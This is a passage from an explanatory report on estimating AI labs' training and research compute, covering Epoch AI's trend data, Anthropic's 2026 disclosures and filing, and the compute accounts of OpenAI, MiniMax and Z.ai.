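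When new points stop appearing at the top of the chart, developers may have stopped making larger runs, or they may only have stopped describing them. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. It used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so fivefold annual growth would have put the record at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. The missing points barely affect a line fitted to all the data since 2020, because the years before 2025 still determine most of its slope.

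### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The record gave outsiders an unusual check on their estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that labs use this measure to set limits on their models.

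According to the essay, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many used considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. Kaplan also suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

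The ceiling applies to the whole run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so Anthropic's total may include work that the main column leaves out. Excluding that work from Anthropic's total would widen the gap between Anthropic's figures and any estimate that was too high.

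"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, pointed out that the statement is consistent with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov took it to mean that some smaller models, probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the ceiling. The statement also covers only released models, while Anthropic's loss chart includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The company uses the last of these as its strongest internal model.

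Nesov's own estimates show how far a careful guess can be off. Before the disclosure, Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that each token passed through 650 billion parameters and that Anthropic used 120 tokens of training text per parameter. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

*6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

The revised guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

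*6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The total is about four times smaller, although neither input changed by more than half. Anthropic's prices had been one check on the first guess, but Nesov could also fit the second guess to them by assuming lower chip utilization when serving customers.

The estimated number of chips fell only by half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov now assumes that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit arithmetic on an H100. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same, so two runs with equal FLOP can take different amounts of chip time. Nesov also lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining to January 2027.

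Other responses were about policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models face the strictest duties, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. backslashN thought the news was bad for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since dangerous models might need less compute than the agreements' designers assume. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Epoch AI had projected that tens to hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If other developers resemble Anthropic, fewer models at a given level of ability will exceed that threshold.

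Anthropic's disclosure may barely change the published growth rate, which follows the very largest runs. xAI holds the record, and the disclosure doesn't affect xAI's figure. The disclosure casts more doubt on a common assumption in forecasts, that the most capable models are also near the top of the training compute chart.

### Telling measured points from guesses

On Epoch AI's charts, a small question mark means that a model's record is speculative. Records without one can still be uncertain by a factor of ten, so it helps to open the entry, which has a field for the method of estimating training compute and, in many cases, notes on how Epoch AI reached the number.

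A training compute figure is close to a measurement if the developer published the compute, the chip-hours and type of chip, or both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The figure for DeepSeek V3 qualifies because DeepSeek published all of these except the compute itself. A figure is an inference if the notes mention benchmark scores, leaks, remarks about cost or the size of a rival's model. A developer's vague wording is also weak evidence, since "months" of training could mean two or ten.

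For its breakdown of growth, Epoch AI calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the models and fitting the line again. The intervals show how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of most recent models, nearly every sample will contain the same error, and the interval won't reflect it.

### What a threefold overestimate does

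Suppose the compute used in the largest training run actually grows fourfold each year, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Suppose also that outsiders know the figures through 2024 exactly but overestimate those for 2025 and 2026 by a factor of three.

| Year | True FLOP | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 2021 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
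| 2023 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2024 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute. An error in one year changes the slope in proportion to that year's distance from the middle of the period, here 2023. The years 2025 and 2026 are two and three years from the middle, the squared distances of all seven years add up to 28, and the base-10 logarithm of three is 0.477. The slope therefore rises by:

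*(2 × 0.477 + 3 × 0.477) ÷ 28 = 0.085*

10 to the power 0.085 is about 1.22, so the fitted growth rate is 4.9-fold a year instead of fourfold. If a published rate of fivefold a year contained this error, the true rate would be about 4.1-fold.

The error in the forecast is larger than the error in the growth rate. Extending the fitted line to 2028 gives a largest training run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, when the true figure would be 6.6 × 10²⁷. A forecaster who expected some capability to arrive with a run of 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would predict it about ten months too early.

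The effect of errors in the estimates depends on which points are wrong. If outsiders had overestimated all seven runs threefold, the growth rate would still be exactly fourfold a year, and only the level of the line would be too high. A line fitted only to 2024, 2025 and 2026, with the same two errors, would give 6.9-fold growth a year. The evidence is weakest for recent years, so fitting only those years is risky even when the trend seems to have changed.

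## Estimating research computing beyond the final run

The published trend covers only final runs, so it omits most of the computing a lab does to develop its models. Outsiders estimate the rest by taking a company's total R&D compute spending for a year, from leaked or published accounts, and subtracting the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models it released.

### Experiments, failures and synthetic data

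Before a lab commits months of chip time to a new design, it trains small versions and then larger ones to see whether an improvement persists as the model grows. Researchers call these *derisking runs*. Labs also use computing for runs that fail, models they never release, and basic research that may not help any current model.

Labs also use compute to make synthetic data. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer does this. One model writes solutions to problems while a second reviews and tests them. The results pass through four filters, including a trial run of the code and spot checks by people. Other AI agents turn real professional work into practice tasks for reinforcement learning and check that each task has a solution. Most of this work is inference, but it belongs in R&D compute because it serves no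 customers.

The boundary between research computing and the final run is often unclear. A company may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Denain and Wu count only the released model's training. If a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base model's training once.

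That rule can make a new model's final run look very small. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and the company spent one month giving it more reinforcement learning. If GLM-5.3 started from the same base model, only that month counts as new final-run compute, and building the practice tasks counts as other R&D.

### OpenAI's $5 billion

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 from reports in The Information and The New York Times. Their journalists had seen documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the fourth-quarter figures are projections.

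| Reported item for 2024 | Reported amount | Epoch AI's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train models | $3 billion | $3 billion of R&D compute |
| Research compute, amortized over several years | $1 billion | $2 billion of R&D compute |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | About $2 billion of inference |

The $1 billion for research is one year's share of a larger sum. The reports do not give the number of years it was spread over, so Epoch AI assumed two, which puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion. Epoch AI added this to the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

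The estimate depends heavily on the two-year assumption. If OpenAI spreads the cost over four years, it spent $4 billion on research compute and $7 billion on total R&D compute. If the $1 billion is what it spent that year, total R&D compute was $4 billion. The calculation also assumes that the whole charge comes from computing OpenAI used in 2024. If part of it pays for research done in 2023, the true figure for 2024 is lower.

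Epoch AI checked the reported amounts against OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. Compute spending of about $6 billion would fit with that, and the three reported items add up to $5.8 billion. The check supports the reports but cannot show whether two years was the right assumption.

### What OpenAI's final runs cost

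A company pays for a training run months before it releases the model, so Epoch AI matched 2024 spending to the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. Counting only 2024 releases would have missed the most expensive run of the year, the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024 and released in February 2025.

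Epoch AI started from its range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours for GPT-4.5 and from ranges in FLOP for the other models. The table applies the chip-hour formula to the midpoint of each range, at $2 an hour and, where the range is in FLOP, 25 percent utilization. Because the low and high values differ by a large factor, the midpoint is the square root of their product.

| Model or group | Range | Cost at the midpoint |
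|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million chip-hours | $370 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | $22 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $5 million |
| Reasoning models such as o1 | 1–30% of their base models' compute | $3 million |

The total is about $460 million if each group is counted once. Epoch AI's simulation gave 9.6 percent of $5 billion, or $480 million, which Epoch AI rounds to $500 million.

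GPT-4.5 accounts for four-fifths of the estimated cost of final runs, so its uncertainty matters most. With the most chips, the longest run and a price of $3 an hour, it would have cost $1.19 billion. Even then, final runs would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion. To reach half, they would have to cost $2.5 billion, five times the estimate. It is therefore much more certain that final runs took a minority of the spending than that they took 9.6 percent. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 vary independently, the middle 80 percent of its plausible costs range from about $200 million to $750 million, and the share of final runs ranges from about 6 to 17 percent. Changing the amortization assumption alone moves the share between 7 and 12 percent.

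The choice of dates could change the estimate even more. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about a month before the end of Epoch AI's window. If OpenAI had delayed the release to April 2025, the same method would have put final runs at less than 2 percent of R&D compute, although OpenAI would have spent the same money on the same work.

### Two companies with published accounts

For a long time the only case was OpenAI in 2024, which might have been unusual. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents included what each had spent on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu applied the same method, again with a lag of one quarter.

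| Company | Spending period | Models released in | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 – March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu's estimates come from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and records the spread of the results. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew one utilization rate and one hourly price and applied both to all the models. A round with 20 percent utilization and a price of $2.50 makes every model about twice as expensive as a round with 30 percent and $1.80. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the high and low draws would have partly canceled out, and the range for the total would have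 been too narrow. Using one price for every model makes sense, since a company rents all its chips in the same market. Using one utilization rate is less convincing, since utilization can differ from one model to the next.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax has not disclosed enough to determine the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. The median is about 40 percent of their estimate of MiniMax's spending on final runs, a proportion they consider reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025.

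Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This is too low as an estimate for the rest of the company, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the final runs but left its experiments in the R&D total. If video also took 32.7 percent of R&D compute, the corrected share would be about 18 percent (12.2 ÷ 0.673). The right correction may be smaller. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in August 2026 that text models were getting about four times the training resources of video models, according to a Chinese news report (刘, 2026, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*). If 2025 was similar, the corrected share would be about 15 percent. But MiniMax earned more of its money from consumer products such as Hailuo in 2025, so video may have had a larger part of the budget then.

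The $141 million in the table also appears to be wrong. The stated period includes the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. MiniMax spent $141 million in calendar 2024, which is probably where the table's number came from. Adding about $38 million for the last quarter of 2024 brings the total for the stated period to about $180 million.

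Denain and Wu probably used the larger total when they calculated the 22.6 percent share. Removing Hailuo lowers the share by 10.4 percentage points. That is $19 million of $180 million, close to their $18 million median for Hailuo 02, but only $15 million of $141 million. The 22.6 percent therefore needs no correction. Even if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would still be a minority, at about 40 percent of $180 million.

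Z.ai's total has a similar problem, which can't be resolved from the published figures. Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of a $216 million total for the second half of 2024. That looks far too low, since Z.ai's research expenses of all kinds were about $305 million in 2024. If the real total was nearer $300 million and Denain and Wu divided by $216 million, the final runs' share was about 9 percent instead of 12.3 percent. Z.ai's figure also covers only payments to outside computing companies, so adding the cost of its own servers would lower the share a little further.

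### How far the rule reaches

Three companies are a small sample, and all three estimates cover spending in 2024 and 2025. MiniMax's research expenses, including pay, rose 139 percent to $297 million in the first half of 2026, as 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026). Z.ai's rose 34 percent to about $317 million, mainly because it invested more in training models. The shares may have risen or fallen as budgets grew.

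Anthropic's disclosures in late 2026 allow a rough check on a fourth company. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit for most of the Claude models released that year, costs about $225 million at $2 an hour and 25 percent utilization. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if half of the run's operations were reinforcement learning at 5 percent utilization, it would cost about $670 million, or 7 percent of that spending. The check is loose because the spending includes inference and Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but the result agrees with the other three cases.

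Denain and Wu report shares of spending, but final runs take a larger share of computing operations, because other research keeps chips less busy. At OpenAI, final runs would account for most of the operations only if the rest of its research ran at less than about a ninth of their utilization. If final runs ran at 25 percent utilization, the rest would have to run below 3 percent, which is possible for some reinforcement learning but unlikely for a whole research program. At MiniMax, where final runs took a larger share of the money, the other work would have to run below about 7 percent.

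Cottier and colleagues' full development method gives the final run a much larger share, about 45 percent of the chip time that goes into a model, based on a median factor of 2.2 for experiments and failed runs. They counted work on one model at a time, for models released by 2023. Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers ran, including work toward later models and failed projects. Their shares imply that a company's R&D compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as its final runs. The factor of 2.2 is better suited to estimating what one model took to develop, and the larger factors to estimating a company's yearly research budget.

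### GPT-5, a smaller run in a larger budget

Neither multiplier would have worked for OpenAI in 2025. GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The projection comes from The Information, and Epoch AI's later figures roughly agree with it. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. That puts the 2025 budget near $17 billion, about half of which went to R&D.

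The final run shrank because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for *post-training* (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow). New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

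In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million and $2 million. These amounts show only the proportions. According to a note in the same article, GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million.

That does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that experiments were the constraint. Scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing, and each test uses more computing on a larger model because the model has to work through the practice tasks. It also requires high-quality training data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

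If GPT-5's final run had cost $370 million, the midpoint for GPT-4.5, it would have taken about 4 percent of the $9 billion. It probably cost less, but the saving in dollars may have been smaller than the reduction in FLOP because reinforcement learning uses more chip time per operation. An analyst who estimated OpenAI's R&D compute as ten times the cost of its newest flagship run would have concluded that the company was cutting its research, when spending had risen by 80 percent. Spending would still have risen substantially under a four-year assumption instead of a two-year one, which would put the 2024 figure at $7 billion.

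### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some of the experiments the leaders had to run. It can read their papers, hear rumors about what worked, study how their models behave, or train its own models on their models' answers, which is called *distillation*. Even knowing that something is possible saves effort. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger part of their R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does.

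MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits the prediction, and there is separate evidence that it learned from a leader. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. But MiniMax's share is higher than those of OpenAI and Z.ai mostly because of the uncertain estimate for Hailuo 02. Z.ai does not fit the prediction, since its share is close to OpenAI's and may be lower than the published 12.3 percent. Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have picked it up from AI-written text on the web. GLM-5 also came out after the period they studied.

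The final run's share of spending is a weak test of how much a follower saves, because a follower can save on both experiments and the final run. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run, and a follower matches the result with $90 million and $10 million. The follower has saved 90 percent, yet both companies spent a tenth of their money on the final run. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than a tenth of what OpenAI did on R&D compute, but their models were also less capable, so the difference in spending doesn't measure how much they saved by following.

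A better test would compare how much R&D compute different companies needed to reach the same level of ability. This would require accounts that assign research spending to particular models, which none of the three companies has published. Followers may also be limited in what they can copy. Yan Junjie said that training a model still involves too many open choices, including its size, its architecture and how much compute goes to reinforcement learning, so companies' technical approaches will differ widely.

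## Separating inference from research in a lab's accounts

Denain and Wu could compare final runs with research spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai because they had each company's total for R&D compute. For most labs, outsiders have a single figure for all computing, or only a figure for revenue, and have to work out how much the lab spent on serving users and how much on developing models.

### Three ways to split the bill

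The easiest way to separate inference from research is to use a reported budget, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI in 2024. The company's staff have already divided the spending into categories, so the analyst only has to trust the source and interpret the labels. For instance, "training" may or may not include experiments and failed runs. Leaked budgets are also often forecasts.

Without a budget, an analyst can start from revenue and the gross margin:

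*inference compute = revenue × (1 − gross margin)*

Most of the direct cost of serving customers is computing. That cost can also include payment fees and customer support, so the formula tends to overstate inference a little. If the whole compute bill is known, subtracting inference from it leaves R&D compute.

The formula uses the revenue a company earned during the period. Headlines more often give *annualized revenue*, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice what the company earned that year. Using the $9 billion would roughly double the estimate of inference.

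An error in the margin matters more when the margin is high. An analyst who uses 40 percent when the true margin is 35 percent underestimates the cost of inference by 8 percent, while one who uses 85 percent when the true margin is 80 percent underestimates it by 25 percent.

The remaining method ignores the accounts and starts from the work itself:

*inference compute = tokens processed × cost per token*

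This would be a good independent check on the other two, but it needs figures that the leading labs seldom publish.

### Checking an estimate for Anthropic in 2025

In December 2025, The Information reported Anthropic's projections for the year: $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40 percent, $4.1 billion spent on training models, and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Epoch AI used these projections to estimate the company's costs.

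| Item, 2025 | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) | $2.7 billion |
| R&D compute | Reported training spending | $4.1 billion |
| Total expenses | $4.5 billion + $5.2 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Staff and everything else | What remains | $2.9 billion |

By this estimate Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing, 60 percent of it on R&D. Epoch AI calls the figures somewhat speculative because a secondhand report leaves the exact accounting unclear.

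Outsiders could check the projections ten months later. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States. The filing, amended on November 2, contains the company's first audited annual accounts. Revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, within 2 percent of the projection.

The computing total takes some assembly. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. For the fourth quarter, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a ratio of revenue to compute of 0.69. Revenue in that quarter was $2.04 billion, so compute was about $2.96 billion, and the total for the year was about $7.3 billion. (Tully also writes that Anthropic collected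 67 cents per dollar of compute, which would make the total $7.4 billion.)

Epoch AI's $6.8 billion was therefore about 7 percent too low, a small error for an estimate based on one set of leaked projections. Its estimate of total expenses was probably a little low too. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of about $2.1 billion, so its expenses were about $3.3 billion. Compute made up just over 70 percent of those expenses. If that share held all year, total expenses were a little over $10 billion.

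The accounts are better evidence for the total compute bill than for its split between inference and R&D. If the missing $0.5 billion was all inference, R&D took 56 percent of the compute, and if it was all R&D, the share was 63 percent. Both figures assume that the 40 percent margin was about right. For inference to have taken half of the $7.3 billion, the margin would have had to be 20 percent. It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic spent more on R&D than on serving users in 2025.

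MiniMax and Z.ai spent a much larger share of their compute spending on research. R&D took 79 percent of it at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95 percent at Z.ai in the first half, while inference cost only $38 million and $9 million. Both companies had few customers to serve, with revenue of $53 million and $27 million.

### Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line

Anthropic reports one expense called "compute and infrastructure" in its accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts it at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone.

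Anthropic also reports revenue divided by this expense, which it calls compute efficiency. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, reports that the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Together these sources cover seven quarters, and the figures for several of them come from subtracting one reported total from another.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
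|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

This ratio sets a lower limit on gross margin, but Sacra warns that it does not establish the margin itself, because the expense includes more than answering customers' requests. If all of Anthropic's compute spending had gone to serving customers, the company would still have kept 52 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 percent in the third.

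Analysts had little information before the filing. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, used compute figures to infer a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. This estimate was too low, because it fell below the lower limit of 52 percent, unless Anthropic had large direct costs other than computing.

### What an 85 percent margin leaves out

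A much higher figure for Anthropic's margin, 85%, appeared after the filing. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treated it as evidence against people who doubt that selling AI can be profitable.

An 85 percent margin means that direct costs are 15 percent of revenue. That would be $1.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when the compute line was $5.6 billion. If the margin applies to all of Anthropic's revenue, it must exclude at least $3.8 billion of computing, or 69 percent of the line. The same calculation gives 79 percent for the first quarter and 74 percent for the third. Nearly all the excluded computing should be R&D, though it may also include answers to free users and idle capacity. Like any gross margin, the 85 percent also excludes researchers' pay.

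85 percent and 52 percent can both be correct for the same quarter. The higher figure is the share of each sale that Anthropic keeps, and the lower one is the share it keeps after paying for all of its computing.

The 85 percent margin is harder to reconcile with the 40 percent projected for 2025. If both used the same definition, the cost of serving customers fell from 60 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents within a year. Anthropic raised its revenue much faster than its computing, but it also cut prices, which by its own estimate reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of the improvement may come from a change in which costs the margin covers.

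### Who pays for expensive or idle chips

Even inside the company, someone has to decide how to divide the cost of a shared pool of chips among its uses. That choice mattered in the third quarter of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. They run the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for AI companies to publish more about their business.

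Suppose short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as long-term ones, and customers used 30 percent of all the chip time. The $5 billion spent on short-term chips then bought as much time as $2.5 billion would have bought at the long-term price. The rest of the bill, about $4.9 billion, was spent at the long-term price, so the total chip time was worth about $7.4 billion at that price. The customers' share was worth about $2.2 billion.

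| How accountants charge customers' chip time | Inference compute | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| At the long-term price | $2.2 billion | 87% |
| At the average price | $3.0 billion | 83% |
| At the short-term price | $4.4 billion | 74% |

Each rule has a justification. Anthropic might defend the short-term price by arguing that it bought the extra chips because customers wanted more than it had planned for, or defend the average by arguing that research could have waited. The inference estimate doubles from the first row to the last, although the chips and the work they did are the same in every row.

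Idle chips also make it hard to separate inference from research. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has mostly recorded the expense when the capacity became available, whether or not it was used. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that pays for its planes even when the seats are empty. A lab can use idle chips for research, but it then has to decide whether to charge their full price to research. Anthropic does not disclose how much of its contracted capacity is in use.

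Anthropic spreads the cost of its new equipment leases over several years, so its future accounts may be harder to compare with those of 2025.

### How fast the two bills are growing

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. The figures in the filing are consistent with the estimate for Anthropic. Its spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025, or 4.1-fold a year, and spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025. OpenAI spent about $7 billion in 2024 and committed $50 billion for 2026, which would be 2.7-fold growth a year.

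These rates are for the whole bill, but its two parts, inference and research, can grow at very different rates. The margin determines which one appears to grow faster. The table splits Anthropic's nine-month totals using the 40 percent margin for 2025 and two possible margins for 2026.

| | January–September 2025, 40% margin | January–September 2026, 85% margin | January–September 2026, 60% margin |
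|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Inference | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Remainder, mostly R&D | $2.9 billion | $13.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total compute | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | $18.8 billion |

At 85 percent, R&D compute grew 4.8-fold and inference compute 3.3-fold. At 60 percent, R&D compute grew less than twofold and inference compute almost ninefold. Estimating the growth of Anthropic's research from the fourfold growth of the total could therefore be roughly right or off by a factor of two.

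Using an 85 percent margin for one year and a 40 percent margin for the other is also risky. If the 2026 margin leaves out some serving costs that the 2025 margin included, those costs move into the remainder, and research appears to have grown faster than it did.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, the writer Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement for 2025 and the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of all its costs went to Microsoft, as did about 81 percent of its *cost of revenue*, the direct cost of what a company sells.

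Close to half of $34 billion is $16 billion to $17 billion, which is near the $17 billion estimate of OpenAI's total compute budget that year. The match is partly coincidence, since OpenAI also rented compute from other companies, and some of its payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute.

The accounts can also be used to test the split. The Information projected about $9 billion for R&D compute, which leaves about $8 billion of the budget for inference. If all of that was cost of revenue, OpenAI's gross margin was about 39 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's projected 40 percent. Microsoft would have received 81 percent of the $8 billion, or $6.5 billion. That leaves roughly $10 billion of payments to Microsoft outside the cost of revenue, close to the projected $9 billion for R&D.

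This agreement doesn't justify much confidence. OpenAI serves a very large number of free users. If it counted part of the computing for those users as marketing, for example, the $10 billion would include some inference, and the true gross margin would be higher than 39 percent.

### Why counting tokens rarely works

An analyst could avoid many of these accounting choices by estimating the cost of producing a token. This estimate is the hourly price of a server divided by the number of tokens it generates in an hour.

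The second number is harder to estimate, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that providers handle many requests together so that one slow read of the model's parameters serves them all. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many customers are using the server at that moment.

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and generates 40 tokens a second for each request. With 50 requests at once, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $2.78 per million. With 10 requests, it produces 1.44 million, at $13.89 per million. If the provider charges $10 per million tokens, it earns a 72 percent margin at 50 requests and loses money at 10.

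Price lists do not show which is the case. PitchBook points out that a provider may cut its price because its costs have fallen or because it has decided to accept a lower margin. Prices are more informative for open models, which several independent companies can run and sell. Those companies cannot charge less than their costs for long, so their prices are a rough upper limit on what the model costs to serve.

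Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens it processes, and its revenue is a poor guide to the number. Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. List prices in late 2026 ranged from $2 per million tokens for input to Sonnet 5.5 to $50 per million for output from Fable 5.1. That revenue would correspond to 13 quadrillion tokens if all of them were billed at $2 per million, and about half a quadrillion at $50. The true number depends on the mix of models and the split between input and output, and discounts for repeated or non-urgent requests widen the range.

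Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of public companies, to require these figures. It already makes oil and gas producers report their output, average sale price and average production cost. They also want a common definition of a token, because otherwise investors could not compare companies' costs per token.

### Activities that fall between the categories

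All three methods assume a clear line between running models for users and developing them. Several large activities blur it.

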